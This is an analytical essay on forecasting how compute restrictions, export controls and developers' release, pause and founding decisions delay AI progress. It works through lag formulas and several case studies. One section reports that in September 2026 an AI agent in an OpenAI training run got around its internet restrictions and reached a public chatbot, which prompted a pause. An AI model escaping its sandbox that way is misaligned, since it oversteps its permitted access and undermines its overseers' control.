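Forecasters also need to keep a record of each model's original equations and inputs. They can then rerun the model with the actual figures for compute and find out whether a bad forecast came from the inputs or from the model. METR thinks its model probably can't be tested on the years before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years in 2025, and says the change came more from improving the model than from new evidence. It also describes an older model by Tom Davidson that originally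 predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

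## Judging access to compute in advance

We can roughly forecast how much losing 90% of its compute would set a developer back if we know only how fast the leading developers' compute is growing and how fast the algorithms everyone shares are improving.

### The arithmetic of lag

Suppose the leaders' compute grows g-fold a year, and another developer has a k-th as much as they do. It then has what the leaders had some time ago, and the number of years is

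lag = ln(k) / ln(g)

Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute is 1.6 years behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer figure of fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens the lag to 1.4 years. The lag is shorter because, with faster growth, the leaders passed the follower's present level more recently.

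The follower can also use methods that others invented. If these improve everyone's efficiency a-fold a year, effective compute grows by g × a, and

lag = ln(k) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

For a tenfold shortfall, the results are:

| Yearly gain from shared algorithms | Lag if compute grows 4.2-fold a year | Lag if compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 10 months |
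| 10-fold | 7 months | 7 months |

The estimate of algorithmic progress affects the lag much more than the update to compute growth does. Anson Ho's range for software progress is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which gives a lag of 12 months at the low end and 5 months at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is closer to a follower's situation. At 60× a year, the lag would be about 5 months.

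These figures all assume the shortfall stays tenfold. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and a restricted developer's grows only 2.5-fold, the shortfall doubles annually. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that doubling adds about three months of lag every year, even if the developer can copy every method.

### When algorithms need compute

The formula takes algorithmic progress as given. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that it comes from experiments limited by compute. In the paper's model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to a fixed power of experimental compute. If that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the power is ln(3)/ln(5), or about 0.68.

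A developer that has a tenth of the leaders' compute and cannot copy anyone ends up with algorithms that are worse by a factor of 10^0.68, or 4.8, so its effective compute is 1/48 of theirs. It lags by ln(48)/ln(15) years, or 17 months, the same as in the table row that excludes algorithms. If compute determines everything, a lab with the compute the leaders had 17 months ago also has the algorithms they had then.

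Losing compute therefore affects a single developer differently from the whole field. When one developer loses compute, the others keep inventing, and that developer lags by about 10 months if it can copy them. If the whole field lost nine-tenths of its compute, there would be nobody to copy. The delay would start at about 10 months and grow towards 17 as the missing experiments slowed invention.

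Whitfill and colleagues studied slower growth in compute rather than a sudden loss of it. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown.

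As a check, they looked at two model families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though the curves flattened towards the top. This result supports the link from compute to capability, but not the assumption that researchers without extra compute achieve nothing. Epoch AI also observed in its 2026 newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a model of strict proportionality unless experimental compute kept growing.

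Borrowing may also help a follower less than the formula assumes, because most of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* grow with scale.

### How much compute invention takes

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute researchers need to invent something useful. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. He then estimated from each innovation's original publication how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

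Some innovations took very little compute. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they produce the same result faster and researchers could check them without training a whole model. A few of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

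Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. Capping either operations at the level of GPT-2's training run or hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

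But losing half of the innovations could be serious. Suppose they are equally valuable and independent, and together improve efficiency threefold a year. Half of them would improve it by √3, or 1.7-fold, a year, so after five years the gain would be 16-fold instead of 243-fold. The innovations surely aren't equally valuable, though, and the transformer would have fallen well within the hardware cap. The permitted half might therefore contain most of the value, but counting innovations can't show whether it does.

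Barnett lists several other weaknesses himself, and they don't all point the same way:

- Publications leave out most failures. If researchers tried nine ideas that failed for each one that worked, the real cost was ten times the reported one. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to economise, so they may have used more than they needed.
- Innovations build on one another. Suppose a method depends on two earlier ones, and each of the three has an independent 50 per cent chance of fitting under the cap. All three fit only one time in eight.
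- The count mostly omits the follow-up work that checks whether a method still helps in a large model, although this can cost far more than the original experiments.
- Researchers under a cap would adapt, for example by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year, and hardware requirements grew 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations. Eight H100s running at full speed would need four years to do that many, compared with about a day for the experiments behind FlashAttention, a widely used method from 2022.

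Barnett's inference looks fairly safe for existing chip controls, because those controls leave Chinese labs with many thousands of chips. But the inference concerns only the invention of methods. A country could invent methods as fast as ever and still lack the chips to train a large model with them or to serve that model to users.

### Gains that need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked which advances would still be useful to someone with little compute. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and *compute-dependent* if it helps a great deal at high compute but helps little, or even hurts, at low compute.

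Estimates based on published results put the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 times and from mixture-of-experts designs at 7 to 11 times. Both are classed as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation (a way of rescaling a model's internal signals) and rotary embeddings (a way of representing word order), each gave a gain of only about 1.7 times. On these figures, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its models but would miss the largest gains.

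They also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain over a plain version:

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
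| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as confirmation, and the compute-dependent methods did improve with model size. But neither beat the plain version, and the combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. One result also looks wrong, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain version in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above 1. Two models this small and this close in size are also weak evidence about frontier models.

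"High compute" is also relative. The estimate for the transformer comes from 2017 translation experiments that used between 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Chip controls can reduce the extra benefit that comes with each further increase in scale, but they would have to be far tighter to stop Chinese labs from benefiting from transformers at all.

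### Three alternatives to the actual controls

American controls on China's access to compute are the best available test of these ideas, but people who argue about the effect of the controls often compare them with different alternatives.

One alternative to consider is a world without export controls, as Christopher Miller does in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of a machine for printing the finest circuits to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It would have been SMIC's first. Miller thinks that without the controls SMIC would have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. With the controls in place, an American official expected Huawei to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Miller concludes that the controls on machinery greatly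 slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that the controls on chips did not seriously slow Chinese models, which score about as well as American ones.

His argument about machinery is a proper counterfactual, with a date, a blocked purchase and a likely consequence. His argument about models is not, because it compares Chinese models with American ones and doesn't consider how good Chinese models would have been with free access to chips, when they might have been ahead of the American ones.

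The effects of the two kinds of control also depend on each other. Chinese labs could largely make do with either Nvidia's chips or the chips SMIC could make if it had the machines. Removing either control might therefore undo most of the shortage, so each one passes the but-for test for nearly the whole effect, and adding the two effects would count most of it twice.

A second alternative keeps the controls on machinery but lets China buy the chips. McGuire considered something close to this when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. His arithmetic may be right, but the result depended on China accepting the chips. He thought China's earlier refusal of a weaker chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. In November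 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that Beijing was blocking H200s at the border to protect its own chip industry. A counterfactual about what one government permits therefore has to include how the other would respond.

The third alternative is tighter controls. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s. Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the October 2022 rules, and they performed as well as the banned H100. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that if the government had closed this loophole sooner, DeepSeek would have needed H20s, which have 6.7 times less computational performance.

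Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so on H20s it would have taken about 18.7 million. DeepSeek reportedly had 30,000 H20s by early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions*. If all of them had worked together perfectly, the run would have lasted about 26 days. So tighter rules would probably not have prevented V3, but every experiment leading up to it would also have used 6.7 times as many chip-hours.

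### Did the controls slow China or make it more efficient?

Chinese developers say that they are short of chips, and their behaviour supports this claim. Moonshot had to combine capacity from at least two cloud providers to train Kimi K3, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Moonshot then stopped accepting subscribers within 48 hours of the launch because it couldn't serve them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described the same problem a year earlier and concluded that the restrictions had hampered running models more than training them.

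The cause of a delay is harder to identify. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay of DeepSeek's R2 in 2025 to the H20 shortage, but the same article mentions that the company's chief executive wasn't yet satisfied with the model, a problem that more chips might not have solved.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues, by contrast, that scarcity led Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that their American counterparts, with plenty of compute, did not. This is plausible, but every developer gains by saving compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, Nvidia, which has plenty of chips, came out far more efficient than DeepSeek. Scarcity would also be an advantage only if it raised efficiency by a larger factor than it reduced compute. If controls cut a lab's compute tenfold and drove it to become three times as efficient, it would still have lost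 70% of its effective compute.

Some also claim that the controls caused China to build its own chip industry. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours the controls, replies that Beijing has funded this effort since 2014. The controls therefore fail the but-for test as a cause of the effort's existence. They may still pass it as a cause of the effort's present speed, because they could have brought Chinese chipmakers customers and money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

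Some disagreements arise only because people are judging different outcomes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. FDD says that they delay and degrade its ability to do so. Both can be right, because controls can hinder development without preventing it.

We also can't learn from the record what strict controls would do, because nobody has tried them. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the rules forbid it to buy. National chip totals don't help much either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that what matters is whether China can gather enough for one leading lab. It predicted that China could do so for the time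 being, but not once a single model needed millions of chips.

### Counting copies of software

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied whether software developers responded to four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. They counted how often developers "forked", or made personal copies of, projects related to language models on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around these events. After the events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

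They interpret this as a sign that tighter controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models that they could run themselves. There are several reasons for caution:

- They assigned forks to countries by the time of day. Everything up to hour 17 counts as Chinese and everything later as American. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so if they used those times unchanged, the "Chinese" series covers 18 hours of the day, including the European working day and the American morning.
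- The rises are absolute. If the "Chinese" series started out twelve times as large, both series grew by about the same percentage.
- Other things happened in the same weeks. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the last of the four events, and a popular Chinese model would attract forks with or without new controls. Comparing these projects with unrelated software, as Jin and colleagues also did, doesn't remove an effect that is specific to language models.

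Even a perfect count of forks would not measure capability. Forking takes a few seconds, and many users never touch the copy again. The count could rise because Chinese developers were thriving or because they had lost access to something better. At most, it is evidence of which tools people turned to, which is one aspect of the trajectory, but not of whether the controls made the best Chinese models better or worse.

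### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI's capability index is a more direct measure. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026.

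Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says instead that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. This need not contradict Epoch AI. If the best scores on a test are already near the maximum and rise by only 5 per cent a year, a gap of 2.7 per cent represents more than six months of progress.

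Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out three months earlier, though its GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a lag of 21 months without shared algorithms, 12 months if shared algorithms improve threefold a year, and 8 months if they improve tenfold. The measured lag averages seven months, which is closest to the last figure. Chinese labs have evidently made up for much of their compute shortfall with methods, data or outputs from elsewhere, or with better methods of their own.

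The seven-month gap still doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The controls caused all of the gap if Chinese labs would otherwise have drawn level, and none of it if the labs would have been seven months behind for other reasons.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese labs could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such rentals when they exceed the computing power of about 750 H100s. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that people inside Moonshot expect that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around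 mid-2027.

This is a conditional forecast, and we can use the formula to convert it into a loss of compute. If algorithms come only from a lab's own experiments, an extra six months corresponds to having 2.2 times (5^0.5) less compute. If the lab can copy methods that improve threefold a year, it corresponds to having 3.9 times (15^0.5) less. Moonshot's expectation therefore roughly matches the formula if it rents between half and three-quarters of its compute abroad and can't replace any of it.

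But it comes from one anonymous person, and the condition may not be met. Officials will consider licences case by case, and Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. These chips can replace only part of what Moonshot would lose. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

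A year's delay to Kimi K4 would probably have little effect on when the first developer reaches a given capability, because American labs have been first every time since 2023. The field as a whole would not necessarily have less compute either. McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so other customers would presumably take the chips. The delay would matter more to people who rely on models they can download and run themselves, because Moonshot's are among the strongest of these.

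If K4 is late, the rule won't be the only possible cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation, and this has already slowed Moonshot, according to the Business Times' sources. It has also contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November, before the rule could have had much effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the obstacles to distillation should mainly slow the smaller updates between flagships, which depend on refining an existing model. The loss of rented chips should mainly slow the flagships, which need a large new pre-training run. So if Moonshot's updates keep coming on time but K4 is late, a shortage of compute is the more likely cause, provided that Moonshot's overseas contracts did end.

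## Judging one developer's decision in advance

A developer that wants to do something risky can nearly always say that if it doesn't, someone else will. This is often true, but it also matters how much later they would do it. Releasing a model that a rival would have released a week later is very different from releasing one that nobody else would have matched for five years.

A developer is *replaceable* for a given outcome to the extent that others would have produced the same outcome at about the same time. We can therefore express replaceability as a delay, meaning how much later the outcome would have come without that developer.

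### From a claim to an estimate

Suppose a developer has a model with a dangerous skill and is deciding whether to withhold it. Rival A would reach the same point at a rate of 1 a year and Rival B at a rate of 0.5 a year. These rates mean that Rival A would take one year on average and Rival B two, with the same chance of success on any day until then. If the rivals work independently, we can add their rates. The expected delay until one of them gets there is

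1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 years, or eight months

The wait for a rival could be much shorter or longer than the average. There is an even chance that at least one of the two rivals arrives within five and a half months, and a 5 per cent chance that neither has arrived after two years.

The rates have to describe a world in which the developer withholds the model, whereas rivals' past speed includes what they learned from the leader. If half of each rival's speed comes from studying the leader's work, complete secrecy halves both rates:

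1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 years, or sixteen months

If the rivals instead take the secrecy as a sign that the model is valuable and work 50% faster, the delay falls to about five months. If a developer withholds the model but publishes the method, the result will fall between these cases, depending on whether its rivals were using the model or the method.

Constant rates are also a simplification, because a rival that has just started can't finish tomorrow. If we know roughly how far the rivals have got, it is better to estimate when each might finish and take the earliest date. Suppose that each of two rivals is equally likely to need 6 or 18 months. Each takes 12 months on average, but if they are independent, the first to finish takes 9 months on average, because there is only a one in four chance that both need 18.

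### When rivals have causes in common

If the same condition makes both rivals fast or both slow, the average delay goes back up to 12 months, because the second rival is never fast when the first is slow.

Shared causes affect the calculation with rates too. Suppose that Rivals A and B together have a rate of 2.5 a year if chips are plentiful and 0.5 if they are scarce, and that both conditions are equally likely. The average rate is still 1.5, but the expected delay is

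0.5 × (1 / 2.5) + 0.5 × (1 / 0.5) = 1.2 years

or more than fourteen months instead of eight. An analyst who averages the rates first will make developers look more replaceable than they are.

Governments can be a shared cause of delays at several developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Anyone who expected OpenAI to fill the gap would have overlooked that a model good enough to do so was also likely to alarm the same officials.

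A developer's reason for withholding a model can also apply to its rivals. If tests show that a model would help criminals, a rival that builds an equivalent can run the same tests and may also decide not to release it. The delay before a rival has an equivalent model may then be much shorter than the delay before one is released.

### Whom does withholding delay?

A single figure for the delay can also hide large differences between the people who are waiting. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers several ways of getting an equivalent of a withheld model. People might develop one, steal it, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a competitor's. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate λ, a group's average wait is

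1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Commey uses illustrative rather than measured rates, giving well-resourced attackers a total rate of 0.95 a year and defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, 0.70. At these rates, the attackers wait 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43, so withholding the model delays the defenders four and a half months longer than the attackers.

At these rates, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have an equivalent after a year without a release. Releasing the model immediately would therefore raise the attackers' access by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. But casual attackers with no other route would gain the full 100 points, so the defenders' larger gain doesn't show that the developer should release the model.

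A compromise is to give selected defenders the model before everyone else. This gives them a real head start only if they put protections in place before attackers obtain an equivalent and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's starting values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year period succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, it succeeds only 11 per cent. So we can learn little from the length of an early-access period unless we also know how fast both sides move.

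Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanent control by the developer in 18.3 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares depended strongly on the ranges Commey set for the inputs. Permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Someone who prefers a policy could therefore easily choose ranges that favour it.

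Measured rates would help, but nobody has them. Commey cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap doesn't measure how long a defender would wait for a model it can use. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights and still be unable to use them.

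The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. If both are mostly waiting for the same foreign company to release its weights, both will get a substitute on the same day, and withholding will not delay one group more than the other.

### Effects on what rivals do and build

The expected delay is only part of a decision's effect. Announcing a breakthrough can attract investment to a rival even if the developer keeps the model secret. Stopping a project publicly may persuade a government to regulate, or persuade a rival that it has a chance to get ahead.

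A decision can also change which system comes first. In the example with rates of 1 and 0.5, Rival A arrives first two times in three. If Rival A is careless, withholding the model delays the first system by eight months on average but probably gives the lead to a careless company.

Some developers use this as a reason to go ahead. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. But if rivals will build their systems regardless, the careful developer adds another system without replacing theirs.

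Suppose that a careful developer's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has an independent 5 per cent chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 5 per cent. If both build, it is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 per cent

Going ahead reduces the total risk only if it brings the rival's risk down from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent or less. That might happen if the careful developer discovers safety methods that the rival adopts, or wins enough customers to make the rival give up. Each is a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

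Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that building powerful AI first in order to make it safe is functionally the same plan as openly trying to dominate. If rivals see it that way, they will probably speed up, and the careful developer will have less time for safety work than it expected.

### Founding a lab

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all talked about the dangers of advanced AI, and people who share their concerns have long argued over whether these founders sped up the field.

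Critics think the argument that others would have done it anyway assumes too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise and ignores indirect effects. In early 2023, few companies had released anything close to OpenAI's best models. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have felt able to wait longer before its next release. A successful newcomer also shows investors that new companies can compete, which brings in more competitors.

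Defenders reply that a company can release a product earlier without having developed the underlying technology any sooner. If competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to release a product four months early, much more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily also arrive four months early, because the research would have continued in the meantime. They also argue that one more company makes little difference in a crowded field. This argument is stronger now than in 2023, since several American and Chinese developers are close to the frontier.

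Both sides need to say what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. Many of them came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have had less competition but more talent, and it isn't obvious whether its models would have come earlier or later.

A world without any of the three labs is harder to judge. Google's researchers would probably still have invented the transformer, and chips would have kept getting cheaper, so progress might now be only six months or a year behind. Or perhaps nobody would have tried very large models for years, and then progress would have been unusually fast because the chips were already cheap. In that case the founders made the early models arrive much sooner, but sped up later ones by less. Without these labs, companies might also have thought much less about safety. Research proposals from before 2020 would be useful evidence, especially any from other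 groups that wanted to train very large models but couldn't get the money.

The case for founding a careful lab also depends on the lab staying careful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. A fair test would compare Anthropic's conduct with its rivals' in the same year, since pressure to compete affects them all.

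### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions over the following months, and by Commey's count the largest came out 264 days after the announcement.

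OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing it. In August 2019, about 189 days after the announcement, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. If theirs was an adequate substitute, OpenAI's decision delayed public access by about six months compared with releasing everything on the first day, and holding the model back for the last eleven weeks achieved little. If it wasn't, the delay was the full 264 days.

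Gokaslan and Cohen had OpenAI's paper to work from, and the controversy over the decision gave them a reason to build a substitute. The date of their substitute is therefore poor evidence of how long one would have taken if OpenAI had said nothing. Complete secrecy might have caused a much longer delay, but it would also have left everyone else with no warning that such models were coming.

To find out whether the delay helped, we would need to know how much machine-written spam and false news appeared after August and after November, and whether anyone used the preceding months to prepare. OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

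The decision may have mattered more as a precedent. Commey calls it the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Later developers could copy the procedure for models more capable of harm, and a calculation of GPT-2's own delay doesn't include that effect.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited and launched a chatbot with GPT-4, launching ChatGPT brought a popular chatbot forward by at most three and a half months.

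If the alternative was for OpenAI never to release a chatbot, the answer depends on what its rivals would have done. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, and Google had a conversational model called LaMDA. Both companies opened chatbots to outside users in March 2023, but they were partly responding to ChatGPT, so we can't use that date to estimate when they would have acted without it. Release plans they wrote before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 would be much better evidence.

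The effect on the field depends on what attracted the money that followed. If investors needed a product that made AI famous, an earlier launch brought investment forward by the same amount of time. If they responded to how good the best visible model was, GPT-4 would have attracted much the same investment in March anyway.

Even if the launch brought all the investment forward by three and a half months, it did not bring later AI forward by that much. Suppose the new money made research 30 per cent faster. The field would then gain

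0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 months

of progress at the old speed. The gain could grow if better AI then sped up research, or shrink if the launch also led governments to regulate sooner. Chip orders and funding agreements from the winter of 2022–23 would help to show whether investors moved before GPT-4 came out, although some of them may have known that it was coming.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

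On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives 1 October as the end date.

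One alternative was to abandon the affected run, close the gap and let everything else continue. Compared with that, the pause set OpenAI's training back by at most about eleven days, plus the time it took to restart.

The effect on the frontier was probably even smaller, because Anthropic was close enough to OpenAI to substitute for it. Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, from mid-November, reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index and was three points behind on another. When two companies are that close, a short pause by one mainly affects which of them leads. The pause may still have set OpenAI back, since it might otherwise have been ahead. Comparing OpenAI's training schedule from before 20 September with what happened afterwards would largely settle whether it did.

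A pause can have a much larger effect if rivals join it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Suppose that a company pauses for two months, after which there is a 20 per cent chance that its equally advanced rival joins it in pausing for another ten. The expected delay to the frontier is 0.2 × 10 = 2 months, and the company risks losing two months to its rival. If the company assumed that its rival would carry on regardless, it would calculate an expected delay of zero.

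The conditions for ending OpenAI's pause concerned the company's own security and not its rivals, so it was not a pause of this kind. But there is some evidence that the chance of rivals joining a pause is above zero. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company was willing to slow down alongside other labs. It also reports that companies feared antitrust problems if they agreed on a pause among themselves. Irving also acknowledges that a company in a conditional pause must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are following.

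To learn whether the September pause influenced anyone, we would need to know whether other labs checked their own internet restrictions or postponed training runs because of it. Their managers' messages from that week would be better evidence than their public statements.

### Leaving a frontier lab

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* on 8 October 2026. He grants that researchers who stay have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He invites people to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

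For one researcher, the natural contrast is between leaving now and staying for, say, two more years. The main substitute is whoever takes over the job. If the company needs six months to find someone who is 80 per cent as productive, it loses

6 + 0.2 × 18 = 9.6 months

of the researcher's work over the two years. Whether that loss is good or bad depends on the work. If the researcher was making models more capable, the loss slows the company down. If the researcher was finding dangerous flaws, the company may release a less safe model or may have to delay it. The researcher's new employer gains too, but only to the extent that it couldn't have hired someone equally good.

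The first of these losses could be large. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes good AI researchers as nearly irreplaceable. This supports Bengio's call insofar as it reaches people who build capabilities, but it also gives those who stay a lot of bargaining power. Alexander suggests that OpenAI staff could refuse to build a less monitorable kind of model and ask colleagues at Anthropic to do the same. A joint refusal would change what the substitutes do, which no single resignation can do directly. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* gives the fear of losing staff as one reason companies respond to criticism. Staff who have left can no longer threaten to leave, although their example may make the threat more credible when others make it.

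Alexander has also argued against asking careful people and companies to stop regardless of what others do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that this helps the campaign for a global pause but leaves the careful companies weaker if the campaign fails. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* describes an older version of this objection, that criticism mostly discourages the most careful developers, so reckless ones develop the technology first. But in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander gives a mutual pause as his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second.

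Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions of quitting and speaking out help the campaign for a pause and probably don't hurt the careful companies. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work. This objection is moral and doesn't depend on the size of the delay. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build a dangerous system will still think so even if a replacement would start the next morning.

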